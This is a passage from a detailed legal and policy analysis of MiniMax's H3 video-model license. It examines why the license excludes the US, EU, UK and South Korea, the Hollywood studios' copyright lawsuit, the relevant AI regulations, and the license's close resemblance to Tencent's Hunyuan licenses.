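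The studio could also lose its permission to run H3 in Singapore. Software licenses often end, or let the licensor end them, when the user breaks their terms. If Nanonoble validly ended the license over the Berlin advertisement, the studio would have to stop using the downloaded model, and a copyright claim over any further copying would be much stronger.

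## MiniMax's explanation and the Hollywood lawsuit

In its license Q&A, MiniMax wrote that it built H3 "with the goal of global availability", but that video models face more complex and faster-changing rules than text or code models. It said those rules could affect H3 in the areas of people's likenesses, copyright, content safety and responsible deployment.

MiniMax says it excluded the EU because enforcement of the AI Act has begun while the practical requirements for video models are still being worked out. It describes similar uncertainty in the UK and South Korea. For the US, it cites changing regulation and its own involvement in copyright proceedings over AI video.

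MiniMax says it could either wait until every jurisdiction had clear rules, which might take a long time, or release the weights immediately for part of the world and extend the license later. It chose the second, and promised to keep reviewing the rules and to listen to the developers affected. MiniMax says "not yet" in the Q&A, but gives no date or condition for lifting the limit.

Unsettled rules are a reason for caution, but they don't by themselves explain why MiniMax excluded whole countries. It could instead have licensed the weights worldwide and relied on the license's existing ban on infringing uses, or required everyone to request access before downloading.

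MiniMax sells H3 through its API in the same places that the license excludes. It justifies this by saying that it has control over the API but loses control over the weights once they are downloaded. MiniMax says the existence of H3 itself is not the main concern.

### What Ryan Lee said about the United States

On August 3, the day MiniMax released the weights, its head of developer relations, Ryan Lee, said on X that the US exclusion stemmed from the company's copyright litigation with major Hollywood studios over AI video. Americans could still apply for authorization if they committed to safeguards that met US requirements.

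A statement in the Hugging Face thread gives the same reason for excluding the US but cites evolving regulation for the EU, the UK and South Korea, so the lawsuit explains at most one of the four exclusions.

It is unclear how strictly MiniMax checks applicants. According to the Q&A, it may authorize a use after confirming that the applicant has safeguards in place, but under the statement about American applicants, they need only commit to building them. Lee appears to have told one user in the thread that those who apply "will auto get access". That may have been casual encouragement to fill in the form, but automatic approval would do little to protect MiniMax in court.

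### What the studios allege

The lawsuit predates H3. On September 16, 2025, twelve companies belonging to Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in the federal court for the Central District of California. They also sued its Shanghai company, Shanghai Xiyu Jizhi Technology (SXJT), and Nanonoble, the Singapore company that now licenses H3. Their complaint, *Disney v. Minimax* (2025), concerns the hosted video service Hailuo AI, which then ran on the earlier Hailuo 01 and 02 models.

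American copyright law gives the owner of a film the exclusive right to copy it, adapt it, distribute copies, and show it publicly. A company that does any of these things without permission can be liable for direct infringement. Secondary liability makes a company responsible for someone else's infringement, such as a customer's.

The studios say MiniMax directly infringed their copyrights when it trained Hailuo and again each time Hailuo produced one of their characters. They argue that MiniMax is secondarily liable even if its users, rather than the company, made those clips.

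The studios allege that MiniMax downloaded films and shows from the internet, made further copies while cleaning and reformatting them, and then used those copies to train the model. They had no direct evidence of this, so they inferred it from Hailuo's output. For example, the prompt "R2-D2 and C-3PO walking near a spaceship, movie scene" produced recognizable versions of both *Star Wars* droids. The prompt "Kung Fu Panda" alone produced Po, the hero of that film. The studios say the results often included costumes and backgrounds that the prompts had not mentioned.

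This is good evidence that Hailuo's training data contained pictures of the characters, but much weaker evidence of where MiniMax copied them, which became one of the main disputes.

The studios also allege that the trained model "embodies" copies of their works. They argue that MiniMax stored data about the characters in a form from which a machine can reproduce them, and that this fits the legal definition of a copy. This adds little to the other claims about Hailuo, because that model stays on MiniMax's servers, but it matters much more for H3. If a court accepted the argument and found that it also applied to H3, sending someone the weights could count as distributing copies of the films, even if that person never generated a clip.

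Much of the complaint is about advertising. MiniMax promoted Hailuo as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket", and its YouTube channel had a video of Batman, Iron Man, Spider-Man and other superheroes. In a paid Instagram partnership, the advertiser typed "Spider-man and Supergirl kissing in the park", showed the resulting clip and encouraged viewers to download the app. Hailuo's public gallery displayed the prompts behind its videos, so other users could easily request similar ones.

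Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery say MiniMax could have prevented much of the alleged infringement by blocking their characters with controls it already had. Hailuo refused prompts for violence or nudity, and by default it rewrote users' prompts before generating anything. On August 27, 2025, the studios sent MiniMax a letter listing dozens of characters. They sued 20 days later, saying the company had neither given a substantive reply nor stopped.

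The studios want either their losses and MiniMax's profits or statutory damages, which don't require proof of a loss. Statutory damages can reach $150,000 per work if the infringement was willful. In its Hong Kong listing document, MiniMax told investors that the attachments to the complaint identified approximately 500 registrations. If each counts as a separate work, the maximum is

500 × $150,000 = $75 million.

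That is nearly two-thirds of MiniMax's revenue for the first half of 2026, but less than 4% of the roughly $2 billion the company raised in July. The total could be higher because the studios say their lists of works are not exhaustive.

An injunction could be more disruptive. The studios have asked the court to stop MiniMax from offering Hailuo AI without appropriate copyright protection measures.

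### MiniMax's defense

In December 2025, before MiniMax had to respond in court, the judge threatened to dismiss the case because 90 days had passed since it was filed. The studios replied that specialists had told them formally delivering the court papers in China and Singapore could take 8 to 24 months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney, Warner Urge Judge Against Tossing AI-Copyright Lawsuit*. MiniMax denied the infringement allegations that month in its listing document, MLex's *MiniMax rejects Hollywood copyright claims as it pushes for Hong Kong IPO* (2025) reports.

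The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case in April 2026. *In MiniMax suit, Nanoble moves to dismiss Disney’s copyright claims* (2026), a post on the AI copyright blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, covers Nanonoble's motions. Nanonoble argued that the American court lacked jurisdiction over it, that it had not infringed directly, and that a recent Supreme Court ruling, *Cox v. Sony*, prevented the studios from holding it liable for what users did. It also emphasized that training took place outside the United States.

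The location matters because American copyright law generally applies only to acts in the US. If MiniMax copied a film in China to train a model there, that copying might break Chinese law without infringing the American copyright. In May, the defendants said the studios had not identified any scraping, copying or model development in the US. According to MLex's *MiniMax, Nanonoble push for dismissal of studios' US copyright case* (2026), the defendants said the studios were speculating when they claimed that the scraping "highly likely" involved American servers. The defendants also argued that users choose the content of each output.

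The defendants called the studios' case "entirely artificial", according to Law360's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. et al v. Minimax et al*. AI Law Wiki's *Disney v MiniMax Motions Dismiss 2026* (2026) lists as a disputed issue whether copyright owners can use a company's tool to generate infringing material and then sue over it. The studios' lawyers wrote the prompts for many of the examples, but the studios also cited advertisements and clips that other people had made, so their case doesn't depend entirely on those prompts.

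### Why the judge let the case continue

Judge Stanley Blumenfeld Jr. refused to dismiss the case on May 22, 2026, ten weeks before MiniMax launched H3. The lawyers Tal Dickstein and Jacob Seivers, who wrote Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), explain how he dealt with the three main arguments:

- **Jurisdiction:** The defendants had applied to register the MINIMAX trademark for use in the US. The judge held that this was enough, at this stage, to show the required connection with the country.
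- **Ownership of the characters:** The defendants argued that the studios had not shown valid copyrights in the characters apart from the films in which they appear. The judge replied that copyright can protect a sufficiently distinctive character, and that the complaint identified dozens.
- **Infringement:** The examples made by the studios' lawyers plausibly showed that Hailuo readily produces infringing images. The studios had also alleged that MiniMax trained on their material and advertised with their characters, which supported the secondary claim.

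Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Blumenfeld Jr. rejects motions to dismiss* (2026) reports that the judge reproduced the picture of R2-D2 and C-3PO in his order.

The ruling does not establish that MiniMax infringed anyone's copyright. At this stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and asks whether they would support a lawsuit. Blumenfeld wrote only that the studios "plausibly allege" "widespread, intentional acts of direct and secondary infringement", in a sentence that MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026) quotes in part. The studios still have to prove what MiniMax copied, and MiniMax can still argue that it did the copying abroad.

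The case was proceeding on the merits in early August, according to *中 미니맥스, 최신 영상 AI 모델 'H3' 韓·美·EU 사용 제한* (박, 2026), a report for the Korean outlet iNews24. At that stage of an American case, the two sides are normally exchanging evidence before trial. There was no sign of a final judgment or settlement by early December.

### What *Cox v. Sony* changed

Music companies sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers who repeatedly pirated songs, and won a $1 billion judgment. The Supreme Court ruled for Cox on March 25, 2026, three weeks before the reports of MiniMax's motions.

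The case concerned contributory liability, the form of secondary liability that applies to a company that helps someone else infringe. The Court held that the company must have intended people to use its service for infringement. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) describes the two ways to prove this:

- The company encouraged infringement, for example by advertising its product for that purpose. In the Court's earlier *Grokster* case, a file-sharing company had done this.
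- The company offered something with no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. The Betamax video recorder passed this test in 1984 because people could also use it lawfully.

A company is no longer liable for its customers' copyright infringement merely because it knows about it and does little to stop it. Cox had received more than 163,000 infringement notices and cut off only a handful of customers. *In Vacating $1 Billion Judgment, the Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement*, by the lawyers Rzonca, Jacobs and Simler (2026), concludes that providers of legitimate products now have "significantly less risk" of liability for their users' actions.

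*Cox* helps MiniMax less than that suggests. It doesn't affect direct infringement, which is the studios' first claim. It also still allows claims based on advertising, and the Spider-Man and Supergirl promotion is the kind of evidence the studios need. They made a similar argument against the image generator Midjourney in August, saying that *Cox* doesn't protect a company that intentionally promotes infringement, as Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports.

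The studios also claim vicarious liability, another form of secondary liability, which doesn't depend on intent. Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style, LLC et al. v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al* (2026) explains that the company must be able to supervise the infringement and have a direct financial interest in it. In that case, a music publisher's claim failed because Meta's advertising revenue was not a direct enough interest, even though Meta could have stopped the infringement. The studios say Hailuo meets both requirements because MiniMax can block prompts and sells subscriptions to people who want the characters.

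Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) describes two other early rulings that could matter for a company that distributes a model. In the first, authors sued Nvidia over its toolkit for building language models, which included scripts that allegedly downloaded a dataset containing pirated books. The toolkit had many lawful uses, but the judge let the claim continue because those scripts might have none. MiniMax could argue that H3 as a whole is useful for ordinary advertising and design, but that defense might not cover a separate tool made to reproduce a famous character.

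In the second case, a photographer had sent Twitter more than 100 notices about particular pictures and alleged that the company ignored them. The judge let all three copyright claims continue. The studios' letter to MiniMax also named particular characters. MiniMax can respond to such a notice by adding a filter to its own service, but it can't add one to weights people have already downloaded.

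### Does excluding the US reduce MiniMax's risk?

The studios sued before H3 existed, so the May ruling did not address its weights. The table applies their theories to the two ways Americans might use H3:

| Issue | Hosted API | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who generates an infringing clip? | MiniMax's servers, at the user's request | The user's own computer |
| Does MiniMax distribute the model? | No, the weights stay on its servers | Yes |
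| Is there evidence of intent? | Depends mainly on advertising and design | Depends mainly on advertising and design |
| Can MiniMax supervise use? | Yes, it can block requests and accounts | Very little after the download |
| Does MiniMax earn money from use? | Yes, it charges for clips | Often not |
| Can it add filters if a court orders them? | Yes | Only to new versions |

Considering only infringing clips, the hosted API looks riskier for MiniMax than the downloadable weights. MiniMax's own machines make the API's clips, which supports a direct infringement claim, and its control over the service and income from it support a vicarious claim. When someone runs downloaded weights, that user is the more obvious direct infringer, and *Cox* makes it difficult to hold MiniMax responsible unless it encouraged the infringement.

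The best argument for excluding the US is the studios' claim that a model can itself be a copy. In its defense, MiniMax emphasizes that it did nothing relevant in America. But if the law treated the weights as containing copies of the studios' films, the studios could cite licensing and sending them to a company in Los Angeles as distribution in the US, wherever the model was trained. A cautious lawyer might want to avoid that while the question is open.

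The possible injunction is another reason. If the court orders MiniMax to add copyright protections, the company can change its API that day, but it can't recall the weights or make people install a filter. By then, Americans might have built thousands of modified versions.

The effect on damages is less certain. Statutory damages are counted per work, so infringing the same film in a second way wouldn't normally bring a second award in the same case. H3 could still increase the total if it reproduced films that are not yet in the case. Releasing an unfiltered model to Americans after a warning letter and a failed motion to dismiss could also make the infringement look more deliberate to a jury. The maximum is usually $30,000 per work, or $15 million for 500 works, but it rises to $150,000 per work, or $75 million, if the infringement was deliberate.

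There is some evidence that H3 reproduces the studios' characters. VN.ai, a startup that checks AI models for copyright problems, tested 15 models and published the results in October. All 15 produced protected characters at least once, even when the prompt didn't name them, according to Film Pro's *Midjourney возглавила антирейтинг нейросетей по нарушению авторских прав голливудских студий*. H3 also broke VN.ai's "brand safety" standards in 55% of image-to-video tests. Those standards concern harmful settings for a character, such as scenes of violence or drug use, so the 55% figure doesn't measure copyright infringement.

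If VN.ai tested the hosted version, the result weakens MiniMax's reason for treating the API differently. The company can filter hosted requests, but filtering reduces its risk only if the filters work. Film Pro reports that Seedance 2.5 improved noticeably after the studios sent ByteDance formal demands, which suggests that a company can improve its hosted service if it makes the effort.

The strongest objection to MiniMax's explanation is that the lawsuit is about a hosted service, and MiniMax still offers one to Americans. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery cited subscriptions priced in dollars, an American payment company, American app stores, and copies of clips stored temporarily on American servers to show a connection with the US. None of that requires anyone to download weights. If MiniMax wanted to minimize its legal exposure, it would restrict the hosted service first.

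Money could explain why MiniMax still offers Americans the API. The API belongs to the larger part of its business, while many users of the free weights pay nothing. Excluding Americans from the download costs MiniMax little and may push some of them toward the API. That doesn't make the lawsuit a pretext, since a company can sensibly reduce a risk where doing so is cheap and accept it where avoiding it would be expensive. Wanting to sell more API access also doesn't explain why businesses in Japan and Canada can use the standard license. MiniMax's music and image models raise copyright questions too, so they offer another check on the lawsuit explanation.

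Excluding the US from the license is also unlikely to end American courts' jurisdiction over MiniMax. Blumenfeld based that jurisdiction on a trademark application, which has nothing to do with where people may run H3.

MiniMax further weakened its position by putting the weights on Hugging Face, an American company's site. If the weights are copies of protected films, a court could ask whether uploading them there, or letting Americans download them, was the act in the US that MiniMax says is missing. One user in the license thread noted that "nothing actually stops users" in the excluded countries from downloading H3, and predicted that only companies would comply.

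A ban that many people ignore can still have some legal value. As Frankfurt Kurnit explains, discouraging infringement "even halfheartedly" is not the same as encouraging it. MiniMax could cite the exclusion as evidence that it didn't intend Americans to use H3 for infringement, but the license already forbids infringing uses everywhere, so the exclusion adds little to that defense. It would be more useful against a claim that MiniMax distributed copies in the US, although the open download seriously weakens that defense because Americans can get the files regardless of the license.

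MiniMax could have required users to request access and refused those in the US, which would have matched its explanation better. People could still have lied about their location or obtained copies elsewhere, but MiniMax would at least have tried to keep the files out of the US. Relying on the license probably reduces its risk from American businesses much more than its risk from individual users, because businesses have lawyers and reasons to obey the license.

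## Rules on AI video in the EU, the UK and South Korea

MiniMax attributes the US exclusion to the Hollywood lawsuit and the EU, UK and South Korean exclusions to regulation. MiniMax's *Any License Question Ask here!*, its license Q&A thread on Hugging Face, names only one law, the EU's AI Act, and no particular provision of it. For the UK and South Korea, it mentions only "regulatory uncertainties". A company remark in 박's Korean press report is just as general. Any link between a specific rule and H3's license is therefore an inference from the laws that MiniMax has not confirmed.

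### Is H3 a general-purpose model?

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that develop general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, images from text, or video from text.

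H3 generates video from text, so the open question is how much computation its training took. MiniMax hasn't published the figure, but it is possible to estimate how easily H3 would pass the threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token. H3's main network has about 20 billion parameters without its AdaLN branches, which add little work per token, so it would reach the threshold after

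10²³ ÷ (6 × 20 billion) ≈ 830 billion tokens.

A second of 768p video is about 6,000 visual tokens, so 830 billion tokens is about 38,000 hours of video. Training at lower resolution would raise the number of hours, and counting the compute used by attention, which the rule of thumb ignores, would lower it. MiniMax's *M3-the Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) puts the video used to train its language model M3 at more than a million hours. A dedicated video model was almost certainly trained on enough video to pass the test.

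The Commission's guidelines make exceptions for models that pass the numerical test but do only one narrow job, such as enlarging images or reading text aloud. H3 generates clips from text, animates pictures, edits footage and imitates voices, so the exception looks hard to claim. MiniMax also markets H3 as "a general-purpose multimodal generation model". Neither that description nor the guidelines settle the legal question, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

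The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer must also test it for such risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. By the same rough method, H3 would need nearly 4 million hours of 768p training video to reach that threshold. That is less likely, but the public information doesn't rule it out.

### What its developer owes the EU

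The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists five duties for the developer, which the Act calls the provider:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting owners who have opted out of AI training;
- publish a summary of the training data;
- appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere.

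These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, two days after H3's API launch and one day before the release of the weights. The Commission can demand information, test a model, order its recall, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For MiniMax, 3% of 2025 revenue would be about US$2.4 million, so the limit is €15 million, roughly a fifth of its revenue for that year.

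A provider takes on the duties when it first makes the model available in the EU. The European Commission counts both API access and uploading to a public repository as making a model available. MiniMax has sold H3 through a worldwide API since July 31, three days before it released the weights. If H3 is a general-purpose model, the duties already applied when the weights came out, and excluding the EU from the Community License could not remove them.

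MiniMax has gone through this process for M3. Its training summary lists Nanonoble as the provider and Prighter GmbH as the EU representative, and gives June 1, 2026 as the date M3 entered the EU market. Providers have to complete the summary before the model goes on the market, but version 1.0 is dated July 22. The AI Accountability Lab's *Minimax M3* (2026) graded the summary C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, partly because it doesn't list the websites MiniMax crawled.

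On August 1, the day after the API launch, MiniMax's *Terms & Policy* page had no such summary for H3. The page described M3 as "our general-purpose AI model" and linked only to M3's summary. MiniMax may believe that H3 falls outside the definition of a general-purpose AI model, or it may have been late again. A summary for H3 would also be more awkward to write, because it would have to describe where the video came from while the studios are trying to prove that MiniMax took their films. MiniMax did not stay out of the EU, although this would have been a reason to.

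MiniMax also ticked "yes" in the M3 summary when asked whether it had signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance. On September 9, the list of signatories on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) included Black Forest Labs, which makes the rival FLUX 3, but not MiniMax. The Commission cautions that new signatories may take time to appear.

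### Could H3 use the open-source exemption?

Providers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare the two sets of documentation or appoint an EU representative, unless the model poses systemic risk. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, because publishing the weights reveals little about that data.

H3's license would not qualify under the Commission's guidelines:

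| Term in the Community License | The Commission's position |
|---|---|
| No permission in the EU | Anyone interested must be able to get the model, without unfair discrimination by country of origin |
| Separate authorization above $20 million in revenue | Free use up to a certain scale and paid use above it counts as charging for the model |
| No use of H3 or its Outputs to improve other AI models | A license may require attribution and the same terms for later versions, and may add proportionate safety limits, but little else |
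| "MiniMax H3" in the user interface | A license may require credit for the developer |

To qualify for the exemption, MiniMax would therefore have to drop the territorial clause, the revenue limit and probably the ban on improving other models. The exemption would save it little work, because the company already has an EU representative for M3 and knows how to prepare the documents.

### The passage that rewards a territorial clause

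Suppose a company in Tokyo builds a video app on H3's weights and sells it in Germany. Under the guidelines, H3 then counts as a model on the EU market, even if its developer supplied it only in Japan. The developer is normally responsible for the model, but if it has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", the Tokyo company becomes the provider. That company would then need to publish a summary of the training data, which it has never seen.

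This is the clearest benefit the EU rules offer a developer that uses a clause like H3's. The territorial ban in the Community License looks clear enough to qualify. MiniMax has not cited this passage, so it is unclear whether the passage influenced the license.

The exception also never suited H3 well, because it covers a model that its developer first made available outside the EU, and MiniMax offered H3 to European customers through the API before it published the weights. The Commission treats later stages of a model's development as the same model, so MiniMax would have trouble arguing that the downloadable H3 is a separate one. The exception would be much more useful to a Chinese developer with no European API.

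European developers who only adapt H3 are unlikely to take on the provider duties. The Commission expects those duties to apply only if the new training uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the developer can't find out or estimate the original amount, the threshold is normally a third of 10²³ FLOP. The 66-minute LoRA recipe that MiniMax recommends would use about a thousandth of that threshold, even if the chips ran at their full rated speed.

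### Marking generated video

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires the provider of a system that generates video or sound to mark the files in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect that they are artificial. The open-source exemption doesn't remove this duty.

The start date depends on when the system went on the market. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), systems available before August 2, 2026, had until December 2 to comply, while newer ones had to comply immediately. MiniMax's hosted service was available just early enough to get the extra four months. If MiniMax had released the weights in the EU on August 3 and a regulator had treated them as a new system, the extension would not have applied to them.

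A regulator might not do so, because Article 50(2) applies to AI systems, and a file of weights is only a model. But H3's download also includes the encoder, the decoders and instructions for connecting them, which brings it closer to a working system. If a company in Paris builds a video app around H3, that company is the more obvious provider and has to mark the clips.

MiniMax can mark every file generated on its servers before a customer receives it, but people who run H3 themselves can delete any marking step from the software. A developer can try to train a watermark into the weights, though further training may weaken it. This supports MiniMax's argument that downloadable weights are harder to keep compliant than an API.

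Professional users who publish a deepfake, meaning realistic AI-generated footage that could pass for genuine, must themselves disclose that it is artificial. For an obviously creative work, a discreet notice is enough. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, an FAQ from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the extension to December did not cover this duty, so it has applied since August 2. An agency in Berlin must make the disclosure whether it used the API or the downloaded model.

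### The ban on "nudification" apps

The newest EU rule creates the most trouble for open weights. Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has banned certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate images of people without their consent. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) describes the version negotiators agreed in May. That version prohibits selling or releasing a system made to generate such material, releasing a system without reasonable safety measures to prevent it from doing so, and using a system to generate such material.

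H3 is a general video model, so the prohibition on purpose-built systems doesn't apply to it. The requirement for reasonable safety measures could apply, because MiniMax's filters for such material run only on its own servers. The weights might meet that requirement if MiniMax kept sexual material out of the training data or trained the model to resist such requests, but it hasn't published details of either.

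The standard for what is "reasonable" could also be lower for a downloadable model than for a hosted one, since no developer can prevent every later modification. Until a regulator or court decides, a developer that releases an unfiltered video model in the EU risks the AI Act's fine for prohibited systems, which is up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

Of all the EU rules, the ban best explains why a company would sell hosted access in Europe but withhold the weights. This explanation fits the timing. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the amending law entered into force on July 27. MiniMax published the weights a week later, when it was already clear that the ban would apply in December. The explanation also fits MiniMax's stated concerns, which include likenesses, content safety and the protection of minors. It is still an inference, because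 MiniMax has never mentioned the ban as a reason.

### South Korea: broad reach, small fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. It covers companies that develop and supply AI as well as companies that build products with someone else's AI. Under Article 4, it also applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea, so a developer in Shanghai or Singapore can fall under it.

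Article 31 has the most important rules for video. A company must tell users in advance that a product or service uses generative AI, and must label the output. If the output is video, sound or an image that people could easily mistake for reality, the notice must be clear to them. Artistic works may carry the notice in a way that doesn't spoil the viewing.

The Act's wording covers a company that supplies generative AI itself, which could include someone who publishes weights. But the science ministry's guidance places the duty on the business that offers an AI product or service directly to users. On that reading, a Seoul company that runs a video app on H3 has to label the clips, and so does MiniMax for customers of its own Hailuo app. A film studio that uses H3 as a tool is a user and has no labeling duty under the Act.

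Article 36 requires foreign companies without a Korean office to appoint a domestic representative if they meet any of these thresholds in the implementing decree: 1 trillion won in total annual revenue (roughly US$700 million), 10 billion won from AI services, or a million daily users in Korea. MiniMax is far below the first threshold. It would easily pass the second if worldwide AI revenue counts, but if only Korean revenue counts, nobody outside the company can tell whether it passes. Free downloads bring in no revenue, so the API and apps are more likely than the weights to trigger this requirement.

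The Act also sets safety duties for models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, a thousand times the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model. H3 is very unlikely to reach the Act's threshold.

South Korea's rules don't look like a strong reason to exclude the country. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about US$20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. MiniMax could also have passed the labeling duty on to Korean businesses in the license, as it does with safeguards against abuse.

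Korea's criminal law on sexual deepfakes is much harsher. Since 2024, possessing or watching one has carried up to three years in prison, and making or distributing one up to seven. A license clause doesn't protect people who commit these offenses, and the developer of a general video model is not the obvious target. But a scandal over videos made with H3 could hurt MiniMax's paid business in Korea, and that risk may be what MiniMax means by "likeness generation".

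### The United Kingdom: no AI act, unsettled copyright

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act and no general duty to label AI video. The Online Safety Act 2023 regulates search engines, pornography services, and services where people can encounter other users' content. It applies to foreign services that have a significant number of UK users or target the UK market. Fines can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

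A developer that only publishes weights doesn't run any of these services. Hugging Face might, since its users upload files for one another, and Hailuo AI has had a public gallery of its users' videos. If that gallery is open to British visitors, this law poses a greater risk to MiniMax's hosted business than to its release of the weights.

In England and Wales, sharing a fake intimate image of an adult without consent has been a crime since January 2024. Making one, or asking someone else to make one, has been a crime since February 2026. Both offenses cover video and apply to the person who shares, makes or requests the image, whichever tool they use. Someone who knowingly helps can also be liable, but publishing a general-purpose model does not count as knowingly helping.

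The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in 2025, criminalizes making, possessing or supplying an AI tool made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images. Because the offense is limited to tools made or adapted for that purpose, it doesn't cover the official H3, but it would cover someone who retrained H3 to make such images and shared the result. Ministers later promised to ban nudification tools as well.

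Copyright is the more plausible source of uncertainty. British law allows people to copy works without permission for text and data analysis only if the research is non-commercial. In December 2024 the government proposed letting companies train commercial models on protected works unless the owner opts out. After strong opposition from artists and publishers, the government said in March 2026 that it no longer had a preferred option. But training in China would mostly fall outside British copyright law.

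But British law can also treat importing or distributing an infringing copy as infringement, wherever it was made. Getty Images argued that this applied to Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image model. In November 2025 the High Court rejected that argument because the model's weights don't store or reproduce Getty's pictures. Getty obtained permission to appeal. A week after the High Court's ruling, a Munich court decided that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics they had memorized.

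If a British court agreed with the Munich court, downloading H3 in London could amount to importing copies of films. That claim would not affect the hosted service, because an API customer in London never receives the weights. MiniMax's license draws the same distinction between downloaded weights and the hosted service, which makes copyright a better explanation for the UK exclusion than any AI-specific rule. MiniMax has not mentioned the Getty case in connection with the exclusion.

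### Which duties a territorial clause removes

| Duty | Who bears it for downloaded weights | Does excluding the territory remove it for MiniMax? | Does it apply to the hosted service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU copyright policy and training summary | The developer | No, because the API already triggers it | Yes |
| EU machine-readable marking | Whoever supplies the working system | Probably, if MiniMax supplies no such system in the EU | Yes, MiniMax marks the files |
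| EU deepfake disclosure | The professional user | It was never MiniMax's duty | Yes, for the customer |
| EU nudification ban | The supplier and the user | Possibly for the supplier, not for the user | Yes, but MiniMax can use filters |
| Korean AI notices and labels | Mainly the business serving users | Little to remove | Yes |
| Korean representative | The developer, above the thresholds | No, if the API and apps pass them | Yes |
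| UK intimate-image offenses | Whoever makes, requests or shares the image | Little to remove | Yes, for the customer |
| UK ban on importing infringing copies | Whoever imports or distributes the weights | Probably reduces the risk | No, the weights stay abroad |

The clause helps MiniMax most under laws that depend on whether it supplied something in a particular place, but even there the open download causes the same problem as in the US. The European Commission regards a first upload to a public repository "for direct download on the Union market" as placing a model on that market. MiniMax can argue that the license withholds permission in the EU, but a regulator can reply that a user in Madrid can still download H3 with a browser.

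The Commission lists copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure as an example of placing it on the market. If MiniMax separately authorizes a company in Madrid to run H3, it can no longer argue that it keeps the weights off the EU market, at least for that customer. MiniMax asks such applicants for safeguards that meet local law, but a customer's promise to provide them doesn't relieve MiniMax of its own duties as the developer.

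## Other open-weights licenses that exclude places

Another Chinese company had already excluded three of H3's four Excluded Territories from a license. On December 3, 2024, twenty months before MiniMax published H3's weights, the internet company Tencent released a downloadable video model called HunyuanVideo. Tencent (2024) wrote in capital letters at the top of the model's license that the license did not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

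Tencent (2025) put the same heading on its January license for Hunyuan 3D 2.0, which generates 3D objects, and Tencent (2025) used it again in the September license for the image generator Hunyuan Image 3.0. The September license defines the model broadly enough to cover language, image, video, audio and 3D models. Tencent evidently wrote one license for the whole Hunyuan family. HunyuanVideo-1.5, a later version of the video model, still used the Hunyuan license in November 2025, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *HunyuanVideo* page.

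### How closely H3 follows Tencent

The license for Hunyuan Image 3.0 has the same territorial ban as H3's, in almost the same words. The table sets Tencent's text beside the H3 clauses that Atlas Cloud quotes or summarizes:

| Subject | Hunyuan Image 3.0 | MiniMax H3 |
|---|---|---|
| Acts banned outside the territory | "use, reproduce, modify, distribute, or display" | The same five verbs in the same order |
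| What the ban covers | The model and its "Output or results" | The model and its "Outputs or results" |
| First item on the list of prohibited uses | Use outside the territory | Use outside the territory |
| Rights in Outputs | Tencent "claims no rights in Outputs You generate" | MiniMax "claims no rights over the Outputs you generate" |
| Responsibility for Outputs | Users are "solely responsible" | Users are "entirely responsible" |
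| Improving other AI models | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Encouraged but not required | A blog post and a "Powered by Tencent Hunyuan" notice | A blog post, a "Powered by MiniMax H3" notice and an AI label |
| Governing law | Hong Kong | Hong Kong |
| Who needs individual permission | Companies with over 100 million monthly users | Companies with over $20 million in yearly revenue |
| Model's name in commercial products | Not required | Required in the user interface |

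This is too much overlap for coincidence, so MiniMax either worked from Tencent's license or used the same source. MiniMax didn't invent the rule that a Tokyo studio can't show its H3 clip in Berlin. The rule may not reflect much thought about video advertising, since Tencent also applied it to 3D objects.

Tencent counts a company's users once, in the month before it releases the model, so its limit only affects companies that already had more than 100 million users at that point. A startup that passes that number later can keep using that version. MiniMax's limit is based on yearly revenue, so a studio can cross it while using H3, and many ordinary businesses could reach $20 million.

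Tencent's license also treats anyone who uses the model through a hosted service as having accepted the agreement, so the territorial ban applies to someone in Paris who uses a website running Hunyuan Image 3.0. MiniMax, by contrast, sells H3 in Paris through its own API under separate terms.

MiniMax attributes the three older exclusions to regulation, but Tencent had excluded the same three places in 2024, before the EU's duties for general-purpose models, South Korea's AI Basic Act or the EU's nudification ban applied. Tencent gives no reason in its license, but it may have been anticipating such laws, since the EU had already adopted the AI Act.

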